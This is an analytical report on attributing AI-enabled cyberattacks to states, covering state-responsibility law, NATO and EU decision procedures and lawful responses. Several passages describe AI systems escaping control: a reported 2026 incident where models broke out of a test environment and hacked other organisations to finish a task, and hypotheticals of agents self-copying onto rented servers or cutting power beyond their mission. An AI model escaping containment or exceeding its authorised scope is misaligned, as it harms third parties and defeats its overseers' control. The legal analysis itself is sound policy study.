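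Such records could restore much of the certainty lost when attackers use a shared tool. Suppose the investigators who found only the public AI tool then obtained account records whose likelihood was 0.5 if A was guilty and 0.05 if either of the others was. A's probability would rise from 0.47 to 0.90. The hackers' instructions to the tool might also show what they wanted. Malware recovered from a grid company may not show this, because copying documents and opening circuit breakers can begin with the same break-in.

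Allies should treat an AI company's conclusion about who carried out an attack as one piece of evidence. The company may not know who its customers really are, even if it can see what they typed. A state could open accounts under false names, connect through another country's servers and write its instructions in that country's language. Governments considering a collective response would need to see the company's records and compare them with evidence the company did not have.

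Here too, an attack that fits a state's usual behaviour is only weak evidence that the state was responsible. Just Security says the 2025 campaign perfectly fits China's large industry of state-affiliated hackers, who break into many organisations and sell what they find, but that Russian criminals, North Korean thieves or Iranian hackers could run similar campaigns with advanced AI models.

Attackers who run an open model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers leave no records with an AI company. Just Security expects hackers to turn to open models as the models improve. A state planning to black out another country would have good reason to use one, and could afford the computers. Investigators might still find a rented server or intercept a message.

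Usage records are therefore likely to help most against criminals and careless spies, and least when the allies are considering force. They could also mislead the allies in the same way as the missing North Korean code. If ministers came to expect a company's records in every well-proved case, they might take missing records as a sign of innocence, even though a competent attacker would have left none.

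## When a state answers for proxies and AI agents

Suppose investigators know that a criminal gang caused a blackout. The allies still could not treat it as an attack by the country where the gang lives without a legal connection between the gang and that country's government. The rules of state responsibility determine which connections are enough.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) separates legal attribution from political attribution, in which one government publicly blames another. A public accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, because these must respond to an unlawful act by a state. The European Union mixed the two kinds of attribution when it announced its July 2026 sanctions. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) describes criminals, activists and companies that operate under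 Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". The words "instruction, direction or control" closely follow the legal rules, but a hacker can support Russia's objectives without making Russia legally responsible. The EU could still sanction hackers whether or not Russia is legally responsible for what they do.

### Officials, hired hackers and adopted acts

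The main statement of the rules on state responsibility is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues regard those on attribution as customary law, which binds states generally. They cite a UN survey of 163 cases up to January 2016 in which courts and tribunals referred to the articles. Under Article 2, a state commits an unlawful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

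Four of the articles matter most for cyberattacks.

**Article 4** makes a state responsible for its organs, including ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, down to the most junior official acting in an official capacity. The FSB unit that the EU blamed for the attack on Poland is an organ of Russia, so no further link between the unit and the state is needed. A private team can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no freedom of its own.

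**Article 7** covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders. The International Law Commission illustrates it with the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers, after failing to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. In the same way, a state would be responsible for a military hacker who, without permission, used an official network to shut down a foreign grid.

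Article 8 applies to private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. A single order can count as instructions, while direction implies continuing guidance.

Article 11 covers private acts that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, not acts it merely praises. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held that this turned the occupation into an act of Iran.

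The Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies these rules to cyber operations. Rule 15 covers state organs, and Rule 17 covers private hackers, including those whose operations a state adopts. The manual suggests that a state might adopt a private operation by using its own cyber forces to protect the operation from anyone trying to stop it.

### How much control is enough

Lawyers disagree most about "control" in Article 8. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the contras' violations would count as American conduct only with proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they occurred. Extensive American support for the contras did not meet that test.

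The same court applied this test in the Bosnian Genocide case in 2007. Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia had financed and supplied, had murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The judges required evidence that Serbia had given instructions for each operation or had effective control over it. They found neither, so they held that the massacre was not Serbia's act. They did find that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide.

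The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test in 1999, in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. This test required the state to help plan and supervise the forces' military operations, as well as fund and equip them, but not to control each operation. The International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding whether the war was international, and so which rules of war applied to Tadić, not whether Yugoslavia was responsible for what the forces did.

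The next table applies both tests to a gang that attacks an allied power company.

| What the state does | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the gang and leaves it alone | No | No |
| Gives it money, malware and servers | No | No, without a part in planning or coordination |
| Funds it and helps plan its campaign, but lets it choose and run each attack | Probably not | Probably, if the gang is well organised |
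| Chooses the grid, oversees the attack and can call it off | Yes | Yes |

If the state orders the gang to cut the power, the state is responsible under the rule on instructions, and nobody has to apply either control test.

Supporters of overall control argue that it suits cyberspace better because states often work through hackers whose ties to them are informal and easy to deny. A government that knows the stricter test, effective control, can keep its involvement just short of that threshold and still benefit from the attack. Chen and colleagues take this argument seriously but consider it too early to call overall control the law for cyber operations. Most courts and scholars favour effective control, as do the Netherlands and Norway. Overall control would also fail to cover many hackers, because it applies to organised armed groups, and a loose collective that shares a government's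 opinions may have no structure to control.

Effective control is the safer standard for an alliance considering force, because a response based only on overall control would lack support from the International Court of Justice and from the published positions of at least two allies.

The law of self-defence may offer another route. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court said that a state could commit an armed attack by sending armed bands or by its "substantial involvement" in their operations. In his Lieber Institute article, Ducheine therefore separates the question of who carried out an armed attack from that of state responsibility. But the judges did not explain how much involvement is substantial, and held that supplying weapons was too little. An ally could invoke this wording against a state that helped plan a lethal blackout, but not against one that only gave hackers money and servers.

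### Whether an AI agent is a tool

None of these rules mentions AI, and Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons". The International Law Commission explains that an act of a state must involve an action or omission by human beings. Legally, then, an AI agent is neither an official nor a hired hacker. The simplest approach is to treat it as a tool and ask who used it.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* would treat a commander's deployment of an agent as the act that makes the state responsible, so nobody would have to show that an officer approved each later step. But the proposal relies on a documented authorisation identifying who configured and activated the system. An adversary would be unlikely to hand that over, so the allies would usually have to infer the deployment from other evidence.

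Experts at a November 2025 workshop, described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), concluded that AI does not change cyber operations enough to make existing law inapplicable. Some wanted to keep the question open because the technology is changing quickly.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that agents can increasingly "function as actors themselves". They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, run by only about 17,000 people, who had nearly ninety agents each on average. When so many agents act for so few people, it is hard to tell whose agent did what. This is mainly a problem of evidence, and it does not show that lawyers should stop looking for the person behind the agent.

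An AI agent, unlike a missile, can choose a new target, which is a better objection to the tool approach. But soldiers can too, and Article 7 makes their state responsible even when they disobey. So a state is responsible for its army's agent whether lawyers compare the agent to a weapon or to a soldier. That comparison matters more when a private group runs the agent.

### A military agent reaches a hospital

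Suppose a military cyber unit of state A sends an AI agent to disable an army's supply network in state B, which is not in NATO. The officers instruct the agent to stay inside that network. It follows a software supplier's connection into a hospital group in an allied country and shuts down the hospitals' systems, and thirty patients die.

State A is responsible for what the agent did because the unit is an organ under Article 4 and its officers released the agent as part of their work. Their instruction to the agent to stay inside B's network does not excuse A, just as an order against shooting prisoners would not excuse a state whose soldiers shot them.

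It is harder to say whether the allied country has suffered an armed attack, because nobody meant to harm it. The International Law Commission explains that state responsibility depends only on the state's act, not its intent, unless the particular obligation includes a mental element. The dispute is therefore about whether the rule on self-defence requires intent, which Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention.

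Lawyers who say an attack requires intent can point out that the word normally means something deliberate. They can also cite two International Court of Justice cases. In Nicaragua, the judges wanted to know the motives behind the border incursions, and in Oil Platforms, they noted that nothing showed the mines were aimed specifically at the United States. The Oil Platforms remark closely fits the hospital case, since A aimed its agent at B.

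Their opponents can answer that neither judgment set a general requirement of intent, and that such a requirement would reward any state that claimed to have lost control of its agent. The Tallinn experts disagreed about a similar example, in which a spying operation unexpectedly does serious damage to another state's infrastructure. The majority considered intent irrelevant and looked only at scale and effects. They applied the same reasoning to harm that spreads into a third country. Some of the others would not call such damage an armed attack. The majority also warned that it would be hard to show that force was necessary.

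Under a middle position, responsibility depends on what the state should have expected. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law is gradually shifting towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, and away from reconstructing what officials intended. This would protect a state from blame for a freak accident but would not let it avoid responsibility by blaming its agent.

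Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI, though, because AI makes unpredictable or unintended effects more likely, as *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds. It makes more sense to ask whether A could foresee the kind of harm than whether it could foresee the agent's exact route. If A had to foresee the route, it could more easily avoid responsibility by using a less predictable agent. Harm to hospitals is foreseeable, for example, because an agent that can break into one network can break into another, and hospitals are on many networks.

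States have also had warnings. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argued that fully autonomous military agents could cause a catastrophe if their operators lost control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's models, including an unreleased prototype, escaped the closed test environment meant to contain them. They used previously unknown flaws to break into other organisations' systems, solely to complete a test task. A military that releases an agent on a live network after that incident would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent's spread.

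The allied country would therefore have a good argument that the hospital deaths amounted to an armed attack, but the North Atlantic Council might not accept it unanimously. The case for using force would be much weaker, unless the agent kept spreading and A refused to help stop it.

### A hired group's agent goes too far

In the second case, A's intelligence service pays a criminal group to copy documents from an allied grid company. The group gives the job to its own AI agent. The agent opens circuit breakers while trying to keep its access, and the resulting blackout kills sixty people.

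Article 7 does not apply, because the group is not an organ of the state. The International Law Commission instead asks whether the unauthorised conduct "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". It adds that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. If the group had decided to black out the region for a ransom, that would clearly have gone beyond the mission, and the blackout would not be A's act.

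Whether A is responsible for the agent's mistake is less clear. The agent opened the breakers while carrying out the theft, which suggests that the harm was incidental to the mission. A would reply that it paid for documents and that its order did not require a power cut. The allies could ask whether the order itself was lawful, but even that would divide them because the United Kingdom takes a narrower view of sovereignty.

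Responsibility is easier to establish if A's officers watched the operation throughout and could have stopped it. A state with effective control of an operation remains responsible even if the hackers ignored particular instructions. This gives governments a reason not to supervise dangerous agents, since a government that pays a gang and looks away may avoid responsibility for the agent's errors. Giving more weight to foreseeability would weaken that incentive, because A could hardly call an error a surprise if it knew that the group's agent often went beyond its orders.

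The payment is A's act even if the blackout is not, just as American support for the contras was an act of the United States. The allies could respond to A's part in the break-in, but that would be a much smaller wrong than a blackout with sixty deaths and would not justify force.

The same rules would apply to an ally that hires hackers. A US presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 creates a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control and oversight. According to Just Security, the memorandum does not rule out AI agents. If a company's agent spread to another country's hospitals, the United States would find it hard to deny responsibility for the company's actions, because the government controls the programme.

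### An agent that no state sent

In the third case, a private company loses control of an agent during a test. The agent copies itself onto rented servers in state C and cuts off power in an allied country. Neither C nor the company's home state ordered, directed or adopted the attack, so the articles do not attribute it to any state. The quickest remedy would be to ask C to have the servers switched off.

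C may have a legal duty to help. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. Under the wider duty, called due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state's rights. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations with serious consequences and requires the host state to take feasible measures to stop them.

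C would not breach the duty before it knew, or perhaps should have known, about the agent. Once the victim had sent the servers' addresses and evidence of the attack, C would have to act, for example by ordering the data centre to disconnect the servers. If C acted promptly and the agent still escaped to another country, C would have met the duty, which concerns effort rather than results.

States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* treats it as a binding general obligation, and France has called it customary law. But Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm, mainly because there is too little state practice to support it. The UK government argues that states have called the principle non-binding, which suggests that no specific customary rule has formed. Israel notes that UN experts placed it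 among voluntary norms in a 2015 report. Governments may also worry about the burden, because a country with many data centres could receive a large number of demands to police them.

This disagreement would make it harder for the Council to declare that C had broken the law, since two allies are among the doubters. Even for states that accept the duty, failing to stop an attack is different from carrying it out. Some scholars have proposed using due diligence as a standard of attribution, which would make a negligent host state responsible for the attack itself. That would erase much of the difference between tolerating a gang and directing it, and courts have not gone that far.

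A more forceful doctrine holds that a victim state may use force on another state's territory, without its consent, if that state is unwilling or unable to stop an armed attack from there. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria, and Canada and Turkey later made similar arguments. Supporters say that a state should not have to endure attacks because they come from a country with a weak or hostile government. They can cite as precedent NATO's 2001 decision to invoke Article 5 over an attack by al-Qaeda, a private group, without first finding that Afghanistan's government had carried it out.

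Critics, including Brazil and Mexico, object that using force inside a country is using force against that country, even if its government attacked nobody. Article 51 contains no such exception, and the victim state would decide for itself whether the host state had done enough. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed the doctrine. France generally limits self-defence to attacks connected to a state. It treats its strikes on the Islamic State as an exception because the group resembled a state.

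Applying the doctrine to a runaway agent would stretch it further. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were organised groups that planned their attacks, whereas the developer of a runaway agent meant no harm and the agent is not a party that could start a war. An agent might also move between servers in ten countries within an hour. No government could act that quickly, so on a loose reading all ten would be "unable", and the victim could claim a right to use force in each, including any that were its allies. Supporters of the doctrine would at least have to require that the host state had received a clear request and had a realistic chance to act on it.

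## How alliances decide, and how quickly

A government that has traced a blackout to another state still has to persuade its allies to act. The North Atlantic Treaty sets out no procedure for this. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the duty to assist arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and either requests or consents to collective action. In practice the allies would have to make a series of decisions, and a single government could delay several of them.

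### From the first assessment to each ally's contribution

The victim's ministers would first judge whether their country had suffered an armed attack. They would depend on what the grid company told them, and a company can mistake sabotage for a contractor's error, as staff at the smaller Polish plant did. *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (Crowther, 2026) reports that the allies updated their cyber defence pledge in 2026 to require notification of incidents within 24 hours. If a company took the full 24 hours, a short blackout could be over before the other allies heard of it.

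The government could then request consultations under Article 4, and no other ally can prevent them. The dates in NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* suggest that this step can take hours or days. Eight eastern allies asked for consultations on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the Council discussed the Russian jets over Estonia four days after the flight. A country under attack can also skip this step and go straight to Article 5.

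Next, the allies would compare evidence about the attack and the attacker. No government has to share its intelligence, so an ally that held a decisive intercept could delay the other allies by keeping it secret.

The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus. The secretary general often circulates a draft that passes unless a government objects before a deadline. In February 2003, France, Belgium and Germany objected to planning for Turkey's defence in case of a war in Iraq, because they thought it would imply that war was inevitable. Turkey invoked Article 4 on 10 February. The allies reached agreement six days later, but only by moving the decision to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. NATO abolished the committee in 2010, so allies can no longer get around an objection this way.

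CEPA notes that any of the 32 members can veto a motion to invoke Article 5. A veto would prevent a joint declaration and keep NATO's own command and aircraft out of the response. The other 31 could still lawfully help, because the UN Charter allows collective self-defence. NATO also accepts that allies may assess an attack "individually or collectively" and act outside the alliance's coordination. A veto would still do serious political damage, because the attacker would have seen the alliance divide.

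After a Council decision, each ally would choose its contribution under its own constitution. In Germany, the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, although the government can act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. CEPA points out that an ally could vote for Article 5 and then offer only verbal support. Cyber operations depend especially on national contributions because, as Crowther explains, almost all the relevant forces belong to individual allies and NATO itself conducts no offensive cyber operations.

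### Why the victim has to ask

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice ruled that the victim itself must "form and declare the view" that it has suffered an armed attack, and that no other state may act on its own assessment instead (para. 195). Other states may defend the victim only if it also requests help (para. 199). The judges noted that El Salvador had declared itself a victim only in August 1984, long after the United States began acting against Nicaragua.

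Without the rule that a victim must declare itself attacked and request help, a powerful state could announce that a small country had been attacked and start a war on its behalf, even if the small country wanted to settle the matter quietly. Judge Robert Jennings, who dissented, agreed that the victim must need and want help, but thought it sometimes unrealistic to demand a formal declaration and request. His objection would be strongest if attackers had cut off a government's communications. It matters less within NATO, because every ally has an ambassador in Brussels who can make the request.

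The rule could cause problems if another ally identified the attack first. Suppose American intelligence officers learned that a foreign state had caused a deadly blackout in Latvia, while Latvian engineers still suspected a fault. The Americans could share what they knew and offer help, but they could not strike back in Latvia's defence until the Latvian government agreed that the country had been attacked and asked them to. Latvia might also choose not to ask, for fear of a war on its territory.

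### The decision of September 2001

Buckley (2006), who was NATO's assistant secretary general for defence planning in 2001, describes how officials prepared the only decision to invoke Article 5. No government had asked them to. On the evening of 11 September they debated whether an airliner could be a weapon, and how the attacks differed from terrorism by groups such as the IRA. They settled on two criteria, the scale of the attack and whether it was directed from abroad. Nobody yet knew who had directed it, so they made their draft conditional on proof that it came from abroad.

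The next morning the secretary general, Lord Robertson, sent the draft to Washington, and President George W. Bush approved it before the Council met. Almost every delegation was ready to accept it, but a small group first wanted assurance that each ally would decide for itself what action was necessary, and that NATO forces would not act without a further Council decision. Robertson adjourned the meeting while NATO's legal adviser wrote a memorandum confirming both points, and the Council agreed to the text that evening.

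The United States had therefore consented to a statement that others had drafted, which explains why NATO's second condition mentions consent as well as a request. The United States made a specific request later. In *Statement to the Press* (Robertson, 2001), the secretary general announced eight supporting measures "at the request of the United States".

| Date in 2001 | Decision or action | Days after the attacks |
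|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Council agrees that Article 5 will apply if the attack came from abroad | 1 |
| 2 October | Council confirms that it applies | 21 |
| 4 October | Allies agree on eight measures, including intelligence sharing and access to ports and airfields | 23 |
| 9 October | NATO radar aircraft begin to help patrol American skies | 28 |
| 26 October | NATO ships begin a counter-terrorism operation in the Mediterranean | 45 |

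American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, before any NATO operation had started.

One day is probably close to the fastest the Council could decide, because the circumstances were unusually favourable. People around the world had seen the harm, and the victim was the most powerful ally. After a blackout, doctors might need weeks to count the dead. Even Poland, which was quick, took 17 days to name those it held responsible for the December 2025 attack.

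As in 2001, a conditional statement could help. The allies could promise on the first evening to treat a lethal blackout as an armed attack if investigators traced it to a foreign state. But in 2001 only the origin of the attack was in doubt. If the Council also had to make the promise conditional on enough people having died, the allies would be committing to very little.

Allies can move existing forces much faster if they do not need to invoke Article 5. Within 36 hours of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that put more allied forces in the air.

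### The European Union's two clauses

Twenty-three of the EU's 27 members also belong to NATO, so a country whose power grid is attacked may be able to invoke either body's mutual defence clause. Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the other members to provide "aid and assistance by all the means in their power" when a member is the victim of "armed aggression on its territory". NATO's treaty uses "armed attack" instead, but the French text of the UN Charter translates "armed attack" as *agression armée*, so lawyers have good reason to treat the two phrases as equivalent.

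France invoked Article 42(7) after attackers killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015. Its defence minister asked his EU counterparts for help on 17 November, and all of them promised it the same day. The clause required no formal decision by the EU, and France negotiated with each country separately. On 4 December the German parliament approved sending up to 1,200 troops, with reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate, to support the campaign against the Islamic State. As in 2001, political support took days and the first military contributions took weeks.

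The EU's mutual defence clause requires members to help by "all the means in their power", which sounds stronger than NATO's "such action as it deems necessary". But the duty does not override the "specific character" of some members' defence policies, an exception that protects neutral countries such as Ireland and Austria. The clause also states that NATO remains the foundation of collective defence for EU countries that are also NATO members. It does not mention cyberattacks, but EU guidelines from 2017 accept that a member could invoke it over a sufficiently grave one.

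The solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, would be easier to use in the first days of a blackout because nobody has to prove an armed attack or name the attacker. It covers terrorist attacks and natural or man-made disasters. The victim's political authorities must request help, and under rules the EU adopted in 2014, the government must first conclude that the crisis clearly overwhelms its own capacity to respond. The clause provides for help on the victim's territory, so it could bring generators and engineers but would not justify force against another country.

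### American treaties in Asia and the Pacific

The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines. The wording of its joint statements with them on cyberattacks varies a good deal, though the statements are often described as containing the same promise.

| Ally and treaty | Statement | What it says about cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960 | Ministers' joint statement, April 2019 | A cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack" under Article V; the two governments would decide case by case, through close consultation |
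| Australia, 1951 | Joint statement on cyberspace, September 2011 | If a cyberattack threatened either country's territorial integrity, political independence or security, the two would consult and decide on appropriate options |
| South Korea, 1953 | Cybersecurity framework, April 2023 | The alliance extends to cyberspace; the two governments would discuss how the treaty applies there |
| Philippines, 1951 | Defence guidelines, May 2023 | Threats may arise in cyberspace; the guidelines do not say that a cyberattack could be an armed attack |

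Only the Japanese statement comes close to NATO's position. The Australian one promises consultation, much as Article 4 does, although the treaty would not stop the two governments from treating a grave cyberattack as an armed attack. The South Korean text leaves the main issue for later talks. The Philippine guidelines name armed attacks on ships, aircraft and armed forces, including coast guards, but mention cyberspace only as one of several places where threats may arise.

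In all four treaties, each party declares that an armed attack on the other would endanger its own peace and safety, and that it would act under its own constitutional processes. None of the treaties states that an attack on one party is an attack on all. Article V of the Japanese treaty applies only to attacks in territory under Japan's administration, so it would not oblige Japan to respond to a blackout in Hawaii. The Australian and Philippine treaties, by contrast, cover American islands in the Pacific, including Guam, which is outside NATO's area.

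Two governments can reach a decision faster than NATO's 32, and no third country can veto it. Australia invoked its treaty with the United States on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. But if Washington hesitated after an attack on the Philippines, Manila could not turn to 30 other treaty allies, as a NATO member could.

### What the allies can authorise in advance

Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, warned in May 2026 that new tools could cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it "from maybe weeks to maybe just hours". He told TVP World that defenders might need to patch flaws within minutes. Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks* reports that he said at the same conference that the attackers' window can now last only minutes. By December he was saying that the gap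 could once last years but was now hours or minutes, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). His baseline changed from weeks to years, which suggests the figures are more a rough warning than a measurement.

Exploiting a flaw is also only one part of an attack on a grid. InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026) quotes Ellermann-Kingombe as saying that preparations for the attack on Poland had begun about nine months earlier. AI could shorten the other stages too, but the published cases do not show by how much.

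A Council that needs a day to agree cannot stop malware that will open circuit breakers within hours. Engineers and national cyber teams have to stop it, and they need the authority to do so before an attack begins.

The power to share information is the easiest to grant in advance, because a wrong warning takes up only a few hours of engineers' time. The allies could agree that whoever discovers the tools, server addresses or security flaw an attacker is using will share them at once, without waiting to identify the attacker.

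Blocking connections needs more care. A government could allow its grid company to cut a supplier's remote connection as soon as it detects an AI agent on the network. But the same connection might carry maintenance data for a hospital, so the company would need a quick way to restore it. The permission should also cover only the company's own systems, because disabling a server abroad could violate another state's sovereignty.

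Defensive help could also be quicker. Crowther reports that NATO's Cyber Rapid Reaction Teams assist allies with the Council's approval. The Council could give this approval in advance, provided the victim asks for a team. Helping to clean infected computers would not draw any ally into a war. But several countries may ask for help on the same day. At a conference in November, Ellermann-Kingombe called for realistic exercises in "prioritisation, information-sharing, surge support and continuity", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026).

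The allies cannot safely decide in advance that a particular event will count as an armed attack or be met with force. An automatic rule might deter attackers and prevent one government from vetoing a response, but it would need a measurable trigger, such as 48 hours without power, and attackers could avoid it by restoring power after 47. A third country could also use another state's malware to set off a war between that state and NATO. Whether force is necessary also depends on facts nobody can know beforehand, such as whether the attack is still going on.

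In 2001, some allies would not approve even a statement of support until they knew that military action would need a second decision. They are unlikely to replace that decision with a formula now. But officials in 2001 started with almost no guidance, so allies could still save time by preparing legal advice and draft statements in advance and by rehearsing how to brief one another on secret evidence.

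### What the 2026 exercises tested

Most of the large exercises in 2026 tested work that allies can authorise in advance. The CCDCOE's Locked Shields exercise in April brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 nations (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). Teams defended power grids, satellite controls and voting systems against live attacks. In *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026), a CCDCOE representative called language models "a massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders.

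Teams in the exercise faced about 6,000 attacks while also coordinating legal advice, public communication and national decisions (University of Tartu, 2026). They practised governing one country in a crisis, which is different from getting 32 governments to agree.

AI may help with some of these decisions. Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 expert teams at Locked Shields 2025. The agent had to choose which systems to defend first and how to assign people to them. The study found that AI could speed up such planning significantly, but people were still needed to deal with the complexity of real operations. The agent did not have to judge whether an attack was grave enough for a collective response.

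In the exercise at Bydgoszcz, where Ukrainian teams played the attackers, the main task was to keep the public's trust. The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* describes a contest over government communication, whereas FDD credits the NATO teams with defending infrastructure. The Ukrainians' messages blamed the government and offered foreign help. A panel that included academics and disinformation specialists judged that the Ukrainians had narrowly lost two of the three scenarios.

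A German officer at the exercise thought the Ukrainians were faster, more creative and better at using AI, but might have lost because their messages were inconsistent. One Ukrainian participant disagreed, saying that Russia changes its messages every day. If he was right, the judges rewarded a consistency that real attackers do not need. FDD adds that the NATO side struggled to coordinate across time zones. The Council would face the same problem if ministers in North America and Europe had to approve a statement overnight.

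Crossed Swords, held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, trained people for offensive operations. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the exercise introduced AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme for finding software flaws and responding to attacks. Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*, says the exercise also aimed to test the human decisions needed to keep such operations under control.

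NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise ended on 4 December. Amoussou (2026) reports in *Guerre hybride* that participants defended digital copies of power, transport and communications networks. In earlier years they had protected fictional states, but this time they practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries. InternetUA, citing the Financial Times, reports more than 1,800 participants. Other reports give about 1,300, the same as in 2025.

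The Record reported that the organisers of the 2025 exercise kept all seven storylines below the Article 5 threshold. Published accounts of the 2026 exercise mention no Council decision either. Leaving the decision out makes sense, because engineers learn more from repairing networks than from waiting for ambassadors to decide, and rehearsing an invocation might reveal the allies' threshold. But it means the Council's decision, the slowest part of the procedure, gets the least public testing.

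One recent war game did examine a political decision, although the attack was conventional. The newspaper Die Welt and a German military university simulated a Russian move into Lithuania. According to Euromaidan Press' *Wargame reveals Germany would freeze as Russia seizes Lithuanian territory* (2026), Russian forces took the city of Marijampole and the land corridor to the Baltic states in three days, while the players representing Germany's government sought consensus and began with sanctions and crisis preparations. A single game cannot predict what a real cabinet would do. But the players could see who had crossed the border, while ministers facing a blackout might not know for weeks who had caused it.

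## Which responses are lawful and proportionate

Once the allies have decided how grave an attack was and who carried it out, they have to choose a response. Some responses are lawful at any time, while others are lawful only after a particular kind of wrong. The responses below are in roughly the order that ComplexDiscovery reports from allied governments' published positions, with technical help and public blame added at the start.

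| Response | Example after a blackout | Main legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | Engineers, generators, a team to clean infected computers | The victim's consent |
| Public blame | A joint statement naming the attacker | No special condition, and no duty to publish the evidence |
| Retorsion | Expelling diplomats, travel bans, many sanctions | The step breaches no duty to the other state |
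| Countermeasure | Suspending a treaty, disabling the attackers' server | An earlier unlawful act by the target state; no use of force |
| Act under the plea of necessity | Disabling a server in a country that did nothing wrong | No other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril |
| Force in self-defence | A strike on the site that controls the attack | An armed attack and, for allies, the victim's request |

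The allies don't have to try each response before moving to the next, and they can combine several. They might send engineers, expel diplomats and suspend a treaty in the same week.

Retorsion is the easiest response against another state to justify, because it doesn't require an earlier wrong and doesn't have to be proportionate. A government can expel diplomats without giving a reason, and it rarely has to admit foreign officials as visitors. The legal basis for sanctions varies. A ban on imports is normally retorsion if no trade agreement forbids it. If an agreement does forbid it, the government must rely on an exception in the agreement or justify the ban as a countermeasure. Lawyers disagree about freezing a foreign state's assets. Some governments hold that state immunity protects those assets only from courts, so ministers can freeze them lawfully. *Countermeasures in international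 law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) examines sanctions as part of a wider study of the rules.

### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to another state's breach of international law. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) sets out the limits in the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The injured state may act only against the responsible state, and only to make that state stop the breach or repair the harm, not to punish it. The injured state may not use force or violate fundamental human rights or the protections of diplomats and embassies. It should choose reversible measures where possible, and it must end them once the responsible state complies.

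The injured state must also demand that the wrong stop, announce its plans and offer to negotiate. Several governments objected when the Commission drafted these procedures. Britain called the conditions on negotiation "fundamentally flawed", and the United States wanted to delete all the restrictions. The final articles let a state skip the notice in urgent cases, which matters for cyber operations because attackers who receive a warning can move to another server. Costa Rica goes further in its national position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, and would drop the procedures whenever following them would defeat the purpose.

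A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong about the attacker. If it disables an innocent state's network, it has broken the law despite acting in good faith, although the Chatham House paper reports suggestions that good faith could reduce its responsibility. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, knows of no state that has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure. Some states may have carried one out in secret.

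In an emergency, a state can plead necessity even if the state affected by its response has done nothing wrong. Suppose the server directing an attack on a grid is in state C, whose government knows nothing about it and cannot be reached. The victim cannot take countermeasures against C, because C has committed no breach. The victim could still disable the server if that were the only way to protect an essential interest and did not seriously harm C's essential interests. It might owe C compensation afterwards.

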